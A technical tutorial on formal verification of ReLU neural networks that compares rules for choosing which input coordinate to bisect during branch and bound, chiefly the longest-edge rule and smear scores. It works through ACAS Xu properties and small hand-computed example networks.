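# Choosing which input dimension to bisect when verifying neural networks

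## What cutting an input box does for a proof

Neural network verification is the attempt to prove that a trained network behaves acceptably on every input in some set, including the infinitely many that nobody will test. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2020) defines the general problem as showing that every input in an allowed set yields an output in an acceptable set. It calls a verifier sound if a property holds whenever the verifier reports that it does. A complete verifier also never answers "unknown" and never reports a violation that does not exist.

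Many verifiers get close to completeness by dividing the input set. If a proof fails on the whole set, the verifier cuts it in half and tries again on each half, and keeps cutting until it has proved every piece or found an input that breaks the property. For each cut, the verifier must choose an input coordinate, and the number of pieces left to check depends heavily on the rule it uses to choose.

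The networks are mostly ReLU networks. Each hidden neuron takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's values, adds a constant, and applies the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which keeps a positive result and replaces any other with 0. The set of inputs is a box, with a lower and an upper limit for each coordinate.

Properties take many forms, and verification is simpler when they are all converted to one. Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, do this by adding layers to the end of the network. For example, if output A must exceed output B, an extra linear layer computes A − B, which must then be positive. When a property involves several such numbers, the added layers take their maximum if it is enough for any one to be positive, or their minimum if all must be. A maximum can be computed with linear layers and a ReLU, since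 max(a, b) = ReLU(a − b) + b. The resulting network has a single output f(x), and the property holds if f(x) > 0 for every x in the box. Any x in the box with f(x) ≤ 0 is a counterexample.

*Reluplex* (2017), which introduced Katz and colleagues' solver of the same name, showed that this question is NP-hard for ReLU networks by encoding logical satisfiability problems as networks. We therefore shouldn't expect any selection rule to keep the work small on every network, and a realistic goal is a rule that does well on the networks people care about.

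### Bounds, and why they improve on a smaller box

Finding the exact minimum of f over a box is hard, so verifiers compute a lower bound instead, which is a number proved to lie at or below f(x) everywhere in the box. If the lower bound is positive, the property holds throughout the box, but a negative bound is inconclusive because the true minimum may still be positive.

The simplest method is interval arithmetic, which pushes a range of possible values through the network one layer at a time. *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2018), which introduced the verifier ReluVal, gives a small example. The inputs are a distance x in [4, 6] and an angle y in [1, 5]. One hidden neuron computes 2x + 3y, another computes x + y, and the output is the first value minus the second. The property to prove is that the output never exceeds 20.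 Interval arithmetic gives [11, 27] and [5, 11] for the two neurons and therefore [0, 22] for the output, which is too wide to prove the property. The output simplifies to x + 2y, whose true range is [6, 16]. Reaching 22 would require x = 6 and y = 5 in one neuron but x = 4 and y = 1 in the other. Interval arithmetic ignores the fact that both neurons take the same inputs, and the resulting loss of precision is called the dependency problem.

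Halving the range of y gives an output range of [2, 16] for y in [1, 3] and [6, 20] for y in [3, 5]. Neither exceeds 20, so these two calculations prove the property, which a single calculation over the full range could not. Halving the range of x instead gives output ranges of [1, 20] and [2, 21], and because the second exceeds 20, the property remains unproved. The two splits use the same network, bounding method and amount of work, and differ only in which coordinate is halved.

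Wang and colleagues also show that cutting must eventually succeed. A ReLU network and its interval version are both Lipschitz continuous, so there is a constant L such that the output range is never wider than L times the width of the input box. Dividing each input range into N equal parts limits the excess width of the computed output range to at most 2Lw/N, where w is the width of the original box. So if the true minimum of f is positive by some margin, fine enough pieces will all pass. But dividing each of five inputs into ten parts already produces 100,000 boxes, and L can be very large for a deep network. Choosing coordinates carefully is meant to avoid this uniform grid.

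Most current verifiers track linear functions of the inputs instead of just ranges. In the distance-and-angle example, this gives x + 2y exactly, and the dependency problem disappears. In general, though, ReLUs make the method inexact. Suppose the box confines a neuron's input z to the interval [l, u]. If l ≥ 0 the neuron outputs z, and if u ≤ 0 it outputs 0, so in both cases it is linear and the verifier loses no precision. If l < 0 < u, the neuron is undecided, and no single line matches its graph because the graph has a corner inside the interval.

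The usual remedy is relaxation, which encloses the graph between linear functions. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, give the version used in one of the leading verifiers:

- from above, the line u(z − l)/(u − l), which joins the two ends of the graph;
- from below, a line αz, where the slope α can be any number from 0 to 1.

Bunel and colleagues keep both extreme lower lines, 0 and z, and pass the resulting triangle to a linear programming solver. This gives tighter bounds, but solving a linear program takes much more computation than evaluating a formula.

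To turn these lines into a bound on f, one works backwards from the output. Write f as a weighted sum of the neurons in the last hidden layer. Replace each undecided neuron by its lower line if its weight is positive and by its upper line if its weight is negative. The new expression lies at or below f everywhere in the box. Doing the same for each earlier layer leaves a function of the inputs alone:

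f(x) ≥ a·x + b for every x in the box.

A linear function reaches its minimum over a box when each coordinate with a positive coefficient is at its lower limit and each coordinate with a negative coefficient is at its upper limit, so the minimum can be computed without a search. The same procedure can give the intervals [l, u] for the hidden neurons, treating each neuron in turn as the output. One backward pass takes about as much computation as a gradient, according to Li and colleagues, and a graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of boxes at once.

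A cut helps such a bound in two ways. The linear function ranges over a smaller box, so its minimum may rise. The relaxation also improves, because a narrower input interval gives narrower intervals [l, u] for the neurons that depend on that input. For a neuron with z in [−1, 3], the upper line is 0.75 above the graph at z = 0. If a cut happens to divide that interval into [−1, 1] and [1, 3], the gap at z = 0 falls to 0.5 on the first side, and on the second the neuron is decided and has no gap.

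A verifier can also divide the problem by splitting on a neuron instead of cutting the box. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) describes picking an undecided neuron and treating "its input is negative" and "its input is positive" as separate cases. Bunel and colleagues see an advantage in cutting inputs, since a smaller box makes it easy to recompute tighter intervals in all layers, while fixing a neuron may do little for the layers before it. But they also found input cuts inadequate for large networks. With thousands of inputs, halving the range of one barely changes anything. Input cutting is therefore a method for networks with few inputs, where the rules for choosing a coordinate matter most.

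### The loop and its search tree

The whole procedure is a form of branch and bound, a standard optimisation scheme. The verifier keeps a list of open boxes, which starts with only the original box, and then does the following.

1. Take a box from the list and compute a lower bound for f on it.
2. If the bound is positive, the property holds on this box. Drop the box and go to step 6.
3. Otherwise evaluate the network at a point in the box. If f ≤ 0 there, report the counterexample and stop.
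4. Choose a coordinate.
5. Cut the box at the midpoint of that coordinate and add both halves to the list.
6. Repeat with the next box. When the list is empty, the property is proved. If time runs out first, the answer is "unknown".

Verifiers carry out step 3 differently. By default, ReluVal tries the middle of the box. The alpha-beta-CROWN pipeline, as Li and colleagues describe it, searches for counterexamples before any cutting starts and again later on the smaller boxes. The first search moves many trial points downhill on f while keeping them inside the box.

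Rounding errors can make either kind of answer wrong. Wang and colleagues found that some counterexamples reported by Reluplex were false for this reason, and their own tool rounds every interval outwards so that its bounds stay valid. The organisers of the field's annual competition now require the input of a claimed counterexample to lie in the allowed set with no tolerance (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

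The boxes that the verifier examines form a search tree. Each box is a node, the original box is the root, and the two halves of a cut box are its children. A node's depth is the number of cuts that produced it, so the root has depth 0. Boxes that the verifier never cuts are leaves. The tree starts as a single leaf, and each cut adds two nodes and turns one leaf into two, so a tree with L leaves has 2L − 1 nodes and took L − 1 cuts. It makes little difference which of the three one counts, as long as one does not compare one paper's leaf count with another's node count.

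If every path from the root needs 10 cuts, the tree has 1,024 leaves and 2,047 nodes. At 20 cuts, it has over a million leaves. Cutting a coordinate that has no effect on the bounds roughly doubles the tree. If a box needs a tree of T nodes, each half still needs its own T nodes after such a cut, so the total is 2T + 1. Ten such cuts on every path make the tree about a thousand times larger.

If a property holds and the choice of coordinate depends only on the box itself, the order in which the verifier processes boxes does not affect the size of the tree, because it must eventually cut every box it cannot prove. If the property fails, order and luck matter a great deal, because a single counterexample ends the run. Node counts on true properties are therefore the cleaner evidence about a selection rule. They do not measure running time, though, because a rule that needs a lot of computation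 at each node can produce a smaller tree but take longer to finish.

### ACAS Xu, the usual test case

Most of the evidence on selection rules comes from one family of networks, built for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. ACAS Xu advises the aircraft (the "ownship") whether and how to turn when another aircraft (the "intruder") is near. The original design used a table of scores to choose its advice. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, report that this table took over 2 GB even after heavy downsampling, which was too much for certified avionics hardware. They also report that a neural network could approximate the table in about a thousandth of the space.

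The benchmark uses a later arrangement with 45 separate networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation. That leaves five inputs for each network:

- ρ, the distance from the ownship to the intruder, in feet;
- θ, the direction of the intruder as seen from the ownship's heading, in radians;
- ψ, the intruder's heading relative to the ownship's, in radians;
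- v_own, the ownship's speed, in feet per second;
- v_int, the intruder's speed, in feet per second.

Each network has six hidden layers of 50 ReLU neurons and about 13,000 parameters. Its five outputs score the advisories "clear of conflict" (no turn needed), weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right, and the advisory with the lowest score is the best.

*Reluplex* set out ten properties for these networks, and the first four recur throughout the literature.

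| Property | Limits on the inputs | What must hold | Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ρ ≥ 55,947.691; v_own ≥ 1,145; v_int ≤ 60 | the score for clear of conflict is at most 1,500 | 45 |
| 2 | the same as for property 1 | clear of conflict does not have the highest score | 36 |
| 3 | 1,500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1,800; −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06; ψ ≥ 3.10; v_own ≥ 980; v_int ≥ 960 | clear of conflict does not have the lowest score | 42 |
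| 4 | 1,500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1,800; −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06; ψ = 0; v_own ≥ 1,000; 700 ≤ v_int ≤ 800 | clear of conflict does not have the lowest score | 42 |

Properties 1 and 2 concern an intruder that is far away and much slower than the ownship. In properties 3 and 4 the intruder is close and straight ahead. It flies towards the ownship in property 3, and away from it at a lower speed than the ownship in property 4. Where the table gives only one limit, the other is the edge of the input's full range. The boxes have very different shapes. In property 1 both angles cover the full circle, while in property 3 ψ spans only about 0.04 radians. In property 4 ψ is fixed, which leaves four coordinates to cut.

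Property 3 also illustrates the conversion to a single output. Clear of conflict is not the lowest score if it exceeds at least one of the other four, so f is the largest of the four differences obtained by subtracting each of those scores from the clear-of-conflict score.

The four properties differ a lot in difficulty. The Reluplex solver, which divides cases by neuron and does not cut the box, took about three and a half hours in total to prove property 4 on 42 networks. It spent more than four and a half days proving property 1 on 41 networks and timed out on the other four. Property 2 was false for 35 of the 36 networks, which Reluplex's developers judged acceptable because the networks have a strong bias towards repeating their previous advisory. In a study of selection rules, property 2 is therefore mostly a search for counterexamples, where luck has more influence.

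A proof of one of these properties covers a single evaluation of a single network. It does not show that two aircraft will stay apart over a whole encounter, in which each piece of advice changes the flight path and so affects later advice. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) examined this feedback loop and found the system unsafe.

The benchmark is small by current standards. Ladner and colleagues list it in the main track of the 2026 competition, which also includes an image classifier with 138 million parameters. It has 186 instances and a total budget of six hours, or just under two minutes per instance. With only five inputs, it remains useful for studying which one to bisect. Several entrants still cut inputs. PyRAT does so on smaller networks and problems, and CORA divides inputs and neurons together.

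### A network small enough to work by hand

Six layers of 50 neurons are too many to follow on paper. A network with three inputs and four hidden neurons is enough to show how each selection rule arrives at its choice. The box is

x1 in [−3, 3], x2 in [−0.5, 0.5], x3 in [−1, 1].

The hidden neurons are

h1 = ReLU(x1 + 3), h2 = ReLU(x2 + 0.5), h3 = ReLU(x3 + 1), h4 = ReLU(x3),

and the output is

f = 0.1h1 + 6h2 − h3 + 2h4 + 1.4.

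The property, as always, is that f > 0 on the whole box.

Start with the intervals. The input of h1 lies in [0, 6], that of h2 in [0, 1] and that of h3 in [0, 2]. None of these can be negative, so the three neurons are decided and pass their inputs through unchanged. The input of h4 lies in [−1, 1], and h4 is the only undecided neuron. Substituting the three decided neurons gives

f = 0.1x1 + 6x2 − x3 + 2·ReLU(x3) + 3.7.

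Since 2·ReLU(x3) − x3 equals |x3|, on this box the network computes

f = 0.1x1 + 6x2 + |x3| + 3.7.

Its true minimum is −0.3 − 3 + 0 + 3.7 = 0.4, at x1 = −3, x2 = −0.5, x3 = 0. So the property holds, and a verifier ought to be able to prove it. But a verifier does not see the formula with |x3|. It has to relax h4. The neuron has weight +2 in the output, so the lower line applies, and with slope α = 1 that line is x3 itself. Putting x3 in place of ReLU(x3) gives

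f ≥ 0.1x1 + 6x2 + x3 + 3.7.

All three coefficients are positive, so the minimum is where every coordinate is at its lower limit, which gives a root bound of −0.3 − 3 − 1 + 3.7 = −0.6. This is exactly 1 below the true minimum. The whole error comes from neuron h4, which outputs 0 at x3 = −1, while its lower line gives −1.

Plain interval arithmetic also gives −0.6 here, but through a different error. It combines the largest value of h3, which requires x3 = 1, with the smallest value of h4, which requires x3 ≤ 0.

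This example needs a cut only because of the slope it uses. For a general slope α, the bound is 0.4 − |2α − 1|. Slopes of 0 and 1 both give −0.6, but a slope of one half gives 0.4, which is the exact minimum and proves the property without a cut. Verifiers such as alpha-beta-CROWN adjust their slopes by gradient ascent on the bound, so they would verify this network immediately. In a network with hundreds of undecided neurons, adjusting the slopes usually reduces the error without removing it, so cuts are still necessary. To imitate that situation, the example keeps the slope at 1 whenever h4 is undecided.

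With that convention, the first pass of the loop is inconclusive. The lower bound is −0.6, so step 2 does not apply, and the middle of the box gives f(0, 0, 0) = 3.7, which is not a counterexample. The verifier therefore has to cut the interval of x1 (width 6), x2 (width 1) or x3 (width 2), in each case at 0.

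## Cutting the longest edge

The simplest selection rule uses only the widths of the intervals, not the network. If coordinate i ranges over [l_i, u_i] in the box, the verifier cuts the coordinate with the largest u_i − l_i. In the example, that is x1, with width 6.

Bunel and colleagues use this rule in their verifier BaB. Their variant BaBSB replaces it with a form of lookahead, which estimates bounds for both halves under every candidate cut before choosing one. *ZoPE* (Strong, Katz and colleagues, 2021) uses the longest-edge rule in an optimiser for ReLU networks with few inputs. In alpha-beta-CROWN the rule is called "naive", and Li and colleagues list it as one of the tool's two most commonly used rules.

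Finding the longest edge takes almost no computation. With five inputs, it takes five subtractions and four comparisons, while evaluating an ACAS Xu network once takes about 13,000 multiplications. A more elaborate rule has to save enough boxes to make up for its extra computation.

The two halves of a box match in width along every coordinate, so all boxes at a given depth have the same widths. The verifier therefore cuts the same coordinate in all of them, as long as it breaks ties consistently. The whole sequence of cuts is fixed before the verifier sees the network, and the network determines only how far down each path the verifier has to go.

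Ties are common, since a box may well start with several equal edges. The rule's formula doesn't specify how to break them, and a simple convention is to cut the lowest-numbered coordinate. The convention can affect the number of leaves. Suppose all five edges of a box are equal, and both halves can be proved after one cut of the fifth coordinate, while cuts of the others don't help. Cutting the fifth coordinate first gives 2 leaves, but cutting it last gives 32.

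### Fifteen nodes instead of three

In the small example network, no ties arise. The rule produces this tree:

| Depth | Boxes | Widths of x1, x2, x3 | Lower bounds | Next cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 6, 1, 2 | −0.6 | x1 |
| 1 | 2 | 3, 1, 2 | −0.6, −0.3 | x1 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.5, 1, 2 | −0.6, −0.45, −0.3, −0.15 | x3 |
| 3 | 8 | 1.5, 1, 1 | 0.4, 0.55, 0.7, 0.85 (two boxes each) | none |

The verifier cuts x1 twice on every path before x3 becomes the longest edge. It then cuts x3 at 0, so the input to neuron h4 is at most 0 in one half of each box and at least 0 in the other. This removes the relaxation error. All eight bounds are then positive, and the verifier finishes with a tree of 15 nodes.

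Cutting x3 at the root would have produced a tree of 3 nodes, with a bound of 0.4 on each half. The cuts of x1 raised some of the bounds, but no number of them could have proved any box. While h4 is undecided and x2 and x3 keep their full ranges, the bound is 0.1 times the lower limit of x1, minus 0.3, which cannot be positive because x1 never exceeds 3.

Each useless cut doubles the work, so k useless cuts on every path turn a tree with L leaves into one with 2^k·L leaves. Here L = 2 and k = 2, which gives the 8 leaves and 15 nodes in the table.

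### Why the rule always makes progress

Despite this waste, the longest-edge rule comes with a guarantee that some cleverer rules lack. Pick any small width ε. As long as a box has an edge longer than ε, its longest edge is also longer than ε, so the next cut halves an edge of that kind. An edge that starts with width w_i can go through only ⌈log₂(w_i/ε)⌉ such cuts (the brackets mean rounding up) before its width is ε or less. Adding these up gives

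D(ε) = sum of ⌈log₂(w_i/ε)⌉ over all coordinates with w_i > ε.

After D(ε) cuts on any path, every edge is at most ε long. Since ε can be as small as we like, the edge lengths shrink towards zero.

The error of the bounding method on a box is the true minimum of f over the box minus the computed lower bound. Suppose this error goes to zero as the longest edge does, wherever the box lies. Suppose also that the property holds with margin m > 0, meaning that f is at least m everywhere. Then there is an ε > 0 such that the error is below m on every box with no edge longer than ε. The lower bound on such a box is positive, so the verifier does not cut it again. Each path therefore has at most D(ε) cuts, and the tree has at most 2^D(ε) leaves.

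Requiring a positive margin excludes no true properties. The network is continuous and the box includes its edges, so if f is positive everywhere in the box, its minimum there is positive too. If the margin is tiny, though, D(ε) is large. If the minimum is exactly 0, the property is false, but the only counterexamples may be isolated points that the verifier never tests, so it could keep cutting forever.

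The guarantee is usually very loose. In the example, the margin is 0.4 and the error is always smaller than the width of x3, so ε = 0.4 is small enough. The formula gives 4 cuts for x1, 2 for x2 and 3 for x3, so a path has at most 9 cuts and the tree has at most 512 leaves. The actual tree had 3 cuts on each path and 8 leaves.

Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2025) treat the question more generally in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*. Their verifier bounds probabilities, such as the chance that a random input leads to an unsafe output, but it also cuts boxes. They set two requirements. First, the gap between the computed upper and lower bounds must vanish as a box shrinks to a point. They prove that this holds for CROWN, the linear bounding method that alpha-beta-CROWN builds on. Second, the selection rule must be "dimension-alternating", meaning that for every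 coordinate whose interval has non-zero width, repeated cutting must eventually produce a box narrower in that coordinate. They prove that the longest-edge rule has this property.

As worded, the second condition is too weak for ordinary verification, because it requires only *some* narrower box. For the example network, a rule could cut x1 whenever the box touches x1 = 3 and otherwise cut the longest edge. Every box then has descendants that are narrower in each coordinate, so the rule satisfies the condition. But at every stage, one box touching x1 = 3 still has the full range of x3, and its bound is negative, so the verifier never finishes. This box does no harm when bounding a probability, because its share of the total shrinks to zero, but a proof about every input must cover it.

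The completeness proof by Boetius and colleagues relies on a stronger condition, that all boxes still open shrink in every direction. Ordinary verification needs this condition, which means that on any infinite path the verifier must keep cutting every coordinate of non-zero width.

A rule that fails this test may still perform better in practice. Boetius and colleagues got their best performance from their version of BaBSB, which their completeness theorem does not cover. To guarantee completeness, they cut the longest edge at every k-th level of the tree and use BaBSB at the rest, and they report comparable performance. The counting argument above still works for this mixture because the BaBSB cuts never lengthen an edge. The limit on path length grows from D(ε) to at most k·D(ε).

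### How the cost grows with the number of inputs

The convergence proof for ReluVal divides the box into a uniform grid, and its printed formula makes this look much cheaper than it is. Wang and colleagues divide the range of each of the d coordinates into N equal parts and write X_{i,j} for part j of coordinate i. With F standing for interval arithmetic on the network, they define the refined output range as

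F^(N)(X) = ⋃_{i=1}^{N} F(X_{1,i}, …, X_{d,i}).

All the coordinates share the union's single index, so the formula combines the first part of every coordinate, then the second parts, and so on. This gives only the N boxes along the diagonal of the grid, out of N^d. With five inputs split into ten parts each, the formula covers 10 of the 100,000 boxes.

A two-input function shows that the formula can't be meant literally. Let f = x1 − x2 with both inputs in [0, 1], and let N = 2. The two diagonal boxes are [0, 0.5] × [0, 0.5] and [0.5, 1] × [0.5, 1]. Interval arithmetic gives [−0.5, 0.5] on each, so the printed union is also [−0.5, 0.5]. But f(1, 0) = 1, and the true range is [−1, 1], so a verifier that used the formula literally would miss real violations.

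Giving each coordinate its own index and taking the union over all N^d combinations fixes this. The stated limit on the excess width, 2Lw/N, is then correct. Each small box has a computed output range no wider than Lw/N, and that range contains at least one true output, so it can extend beyond the true range by at most Lw/N at either end. The convergence result itself still holds. Brucker and Stell (2025), in *(Extended) Interval Analysis*, give a machine-checked proof that splitting intervals converges for Lipschitz-continuous functions whose interval versions never give a wider output range for a narrower input range.

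The misprint hides the dependence on d. The accompanying text describes splitting the input into "N smaller pieces" and getting an error at least N times smaller. If M is the actual number of boxes, then N is only M^(1/d), and the limit on the excess width is 2Lw/M^(1/d). Halving this limit takes 2^d times as many boxes, or 32 times as many for ACAS Xu. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) cites this exponential growth as the reason input splitting is intractable for high-dimensional problems such as image classification.

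The longest-edge rule is an adaptive version of the same grid. If all d edges start equal, the first d cuts on each path halve every edge once and produce 2^d boxes. The verifier stops early wherever a bound is good enough, which can save most of the work. Where bounds stay negative, it keeps cutting every input, including those that have no effect. Suppose there are five inputs with equal starting edges, only one of them matters, and proving the property takes ten cuts of that input. Cutting that input alone gives 1,024 leaves. The longest-edge rule also has to cut each of the other four at least nine times on every path, which gives at least 2^46 leaves, or about 70 trillion.

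### Feet and radians

Comparing widths makes sense only if the inputs are on comparable scales. In ACAS Xu, one input is a distance in feet and two are angles in radians. An angle spans at most about 6.28, so almost any range of distances worth verifying is the longer edge.

Which edge is longest depends on the units of the inputs, even though the units don't change the function being verified. If x1 in the example were measured in a unit ten times larger, its interval would have width 0.6 and its weight in h1 would be 10 instead of 1. The outputs and bounds would stay the same, but x3 would be the longest edge, and the tree would have 3 nodes instead of 15. With a unit ten times smaller, x1 would have width 60. The verifier would cut it five times on every path before cutting x3, and the tree would have 127 nodes.

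The usual remedy is to normalise each input by subtracting a typical value and dividing by the width of its range. MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN*, a worked example for MATLAB users, gives the constants behind the competition's version of the networks. The divisors are 60,261 for distance, 2π for each angle, 1,100 for the ownship's speed and 1,200 for the intruder's. For property 3, where the intruder is close and flying towards the ownship, they change the picture completely:

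| Input | Width in original units | Normalised width |
|---|---|---|
| ρ, distance | 300 ft | 0.0050 |
| θ, direction of the intruder | 0.12 rad | 0.0191 |
| ψ, heading of the intruder | 0.04 rad | 0.0066 |
| v_own, ownship's speed | 220 ft/s | 0.2 |
| v_int, intruder's speed | 240 ft/s | 0.2 |

In the original units, the verifier would cut distance 12 times and each speed 11 times before it first cut an angle. That is 34 cuts along a path, which would produce 17 billion boxes if every path went that deep. After normalisation, the two speeds tie for longest, and the verifier cuts each four times before it first cuts θ. Distance goes from the longest edge to the shortest, and the verifier doesn't cut it until the sixteenth cut on a path.

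Normalising removes the arbitrary effect of units, but dividing by the full range is also a convention. It treats a tenth of the possible distances as equivalent to a tenth of the possible speeds, whether or not the network responds to them equally. The problem is more obvious when inputs have mixed types. Boetius and colleagues also handle whole-number inputs such as age, and categories encoded as 0 or 1. An age range of 64 years would need about six cuts before it was as narrow as a yes-or-no input, and nothing about the network justifies cutting age first.

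MathWorks's MATLAB example for ACAS Xu reproduces alpha-beta-CROWN settings that assume the competition's normalisation, so it first rescales its networks and input limits. The settings list "naive" as the basic branching method and "sb" (smart branching) as the "enhanced" one, with a patience value of 20 for the enhanced bounds. Judging by these names, the verifier seems to start with the longest edge and change its method only if the problem is still unsolved after a number of rounds. Li and colleagues often prefer smart branching, which also uses the coefficients of the linear bound, but they caution that it isn't always an improvement.

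## Smear scores: interval width times slope

The longest-edge rule ignores the network, and its choices change with the units of the inputs. Multiplying each width by a slope fixes both problems. Let w_i be the width of coordinate i, and let g_i be a number that the output's slope in that coordinate never exceeds in size anywhere in the box. The smear score is

S_i = g_i · w_i,

and the verifier cuts the coordinate with the largest score.

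The score does not depend on units. Measuring x1 in the example network in a unit ten times larger reduces its width from 6 to 0.6 but raises its slope from 0.1 to 1, so its score stays at 0.6. A verifier using smear scores would therefore make the same cuts on ACAS Xu whether the inputs were in feet and radians or normalised.

### Why the product makes sense

Let c be the centre of the box, and move from c to some other point x in the box. The move in coordinate i changes f by at most g_i·|x_i − c_i|, and no point is further than w_i/2 from the centre in that coordinate. (A ReLU network has no slope at its corners, but it is continuous and consists of linear pieces, so it is enough to bound the slopes of the pieces.) Adding up the coordinates gives

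f(c) − ½(S_1 + … + S_d) ≤ f(x) ≤ f(c) + ½(S_1 + … + S_d).

The mean value form limits the spread of the output, from lowest to highest value, to the sum of the scores S_i. Halving the interval of coordinate i removes half of S_i from that sum, or more if the slope bound is tighter on the smaller box. Bisecting the coordinate with the largest score therefore gives the largest guaranteed reduction in this limit.

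In the distance-and-angle example, where the output is x + 2y, distance has slope 1 and width 2, and angle has slope 2 and width 4. Their scores are therefore 2 and 8, which add up to 10, the width of the true range [6, 16]. The rule cuts the angle because it has the higher score, and that cut proved the property.

The score long predates neural network verification. In *INTBIS, a Portable Interval Newton/Bisection Package*, Kearfott and Novoa (1990) used it in a Fortran program that finds every solution of a system of equations inside a box. They described the chosen coordinate as roughly the one in which the functions change fastest, and noted that the choice "introduces an implicit scaling". In a later paper, Kearfott called the rule "maximal smear" and reported that it worked better than cutting the widest coordinate without scaling.

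*Subdivision Direction Selection in Interval Methods for Global Optimization* (Csendes and Ratz, 1997) derives the smear rule from the mean value form and has the most detailed early comparison with bisecting the longest edge. On 39 minimisation problems, the smear rule cut the total number of function evaluations by 74%. That figure depends heavily on one hard problem with five variables, where computing time fell from 18,343 seconds to 1,080. Total time for the other 38 problems fell from 683 seconds to 604. On the average problem the rule saved only 7% of function evaluations, and on one small problem it needed almost twice as many.

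Alexandre dit Sandretto (2019), in *Sensitivity-based Heuristic for Guaranteed Global Optimization with Nonlinear Ordinary Differential Equations*, got a similarly mixed result with a smear-like score for differential equations. The score reduced the number of branches by up to 28% on one problem and increased it by up to 0.5% on another. So the rule can help a lot on particular problems, but one shouldn't expect that on a typical one.

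### Several outputs at once

Kearfott and Novoa had a system of functions, not just one, and a network often has several outputs too. Write g_ki for the slope bound of output k in coordinate i. There are several ways to combine the outputs:

| Variant | Score of coordinate i |
|---|---|
| Maximum | w_i · max over k of g_ki |
| Sum | w_i · (g_1i + g_2i + …) |
| Relative sum | sum over k of g_ki·w_i / R_k, where R_k = g_k1·w_1 + g_k2·w_2 + … |

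Wang and colleagues describe ReluVal as using the maximum, while Liu and colleagues use the sum in their own implementation of it. The formula printed in both papers swaps inputs and outputs, so it literally gives one score per output, but the surrounding text makes clear that the scores are for inputs.

Trombettoni, Araya and colleagues introduced the relative sum in *Inner Regions and Interval Linearizations for Global Optimization*. The divisor R_k is the mean value form's bound on the range of output k. Dividing by it prevents an output with large values from deciding every cut. On their test problems, the relative sum was more robust than the other variants, though not always the best.

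Araya and Neveu (2016) objected in *lsmear* that such scores still treat every function as equally important. Their method solves a linear approximation of the problem, uses the solution to weight the functions by their influence on the optimum, and computes a smear score for the weighted sum. On 66 test problems, it clearly beat the three variants in the table and bisecting the longest edge.

It is usually better for a verifier to use extra layers to turn the property into a single output f, because all three variants then choose the same coordinate. Scores computed on the original outputs can be badly misleading. Suppose A = 10x1 + x2 and B = 10x1 − x2, both inputs have the same width, and the property is that A exceeds B. Since A − B = 2x2, x1 has no effect on the property. But every variant in the table would cut x1 first, because its slope is ten times that of x2 in magnitude in both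 outputs.

Some properties compare two runs of the network, and the slopes may differ between the two inputs. *FairQuant* (2024), which introduced a verifier for fairness properties, averages the two gradients before multiplying by the width.

### Where the slope comes from

The definition requires a bound on the slope over the whole box. Taking the gradient at the centre instead needs less computation, only one backward pass through the network. *Out of the Shadows* (2025) describes such local gradients as typical of gradient-based splitting rules. But the gradient at one point does not bound the slope over the rest of the box.

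A verifier can bound the network's slope over the whole box because a ReLU has slope 0 or 1. A decided neuron has a known slope, and an undecided one gets the interval [0, 1]. Multiplying these intervals by the weights, layer by layer, gives an interval that contains every slope the network can have in the box. ReluVal works this way. The larger absolute value of the interval's two endpoints is g_i.

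A small function shows how both options can go wrong. Let

y = 2·ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 0.1), with x in [−1, 1].

On the interval [−1, 1], the function y = 2·ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 0.1) is 0 up to x = 0, rises to 0.2 at x = 0.1 and stays there. Both neurons are undecided, so the slope interval is 2·[0, 1] − 2·[0, 1] = [−2, 2] and the smear score is 2 × 2 = 4. But y varies by only 0.2, a twentieth of the score, because the steep part covers just 5% of the interval. Using the gradient at the centre instead underestimates the variation. If the verifier takes the slope of a ReLU at its corner to be 0, as is usual, the score is 0.

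Overestimates waste cuts. Suppose a single cut of another coordinate, with a score of 1.5, is enough to prove the property, and cutting x doesn't help. The scores for x are 4 on the whole interval, 2 on [0, 1] and 1 on [0, 0.5], so the verifier cuts x twice before it cuts the other coordinate. Each of the three resulting boxes then needs the other cut, so the verifier finishes with 11 nodes instead of 3. The error partly corrects itself, since the flat parts [−1, 0] and [0.5, 1] get a score of 0 once they are separate boxes.

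Underestimates can be worse. Suppose f = 0.3 − y + 0.01t, where t is a second input in [−1, 1]. The true minimum is 0.09, so the property holds. If the scores use gradients at the centre, x scores 0 and t scores slightly more, however narrow its interval gets. The verifier therefore cuts t forever and never proves the property, because the relaxation of the two neurons keeps the lower bound negative. If the scores use slope bounds for the whole box, x scores 4 and t scores 0.02, and one cut of x proves the property.

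Valid slope bounds can be loose even when no part of the function is steep. The function 3·ReLU(x) − 3·ReLU(−x) equals 3x, so its slope is 3 everywhere, but on an interval around 0 the method allows both neurons to be active at once and gives a slope interval of [0, 6]. In a deep network, such errors can multiply from layer to layer. They affect the choice of dimension only if they are uneven across dimensions, because scores that are all ten times too high have the same order as the correct ones.

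The smear rule can leave a coordinate uncut forever, whereas the longest-edge rule eventually cuts every coordinate. Csendes and Ratz give the example of x1²·x2⁴ with both inputs in [0, 1]. The scores of x1 and x2 start at 2 and 4. Bisecting x2 reduces them to 0.125 and 0.25 in the half next to x2 = 0. Each time the half next to x2 = 0 is bisected again, x2 still has twice the score of x1, so the rule never cuts x1 there.

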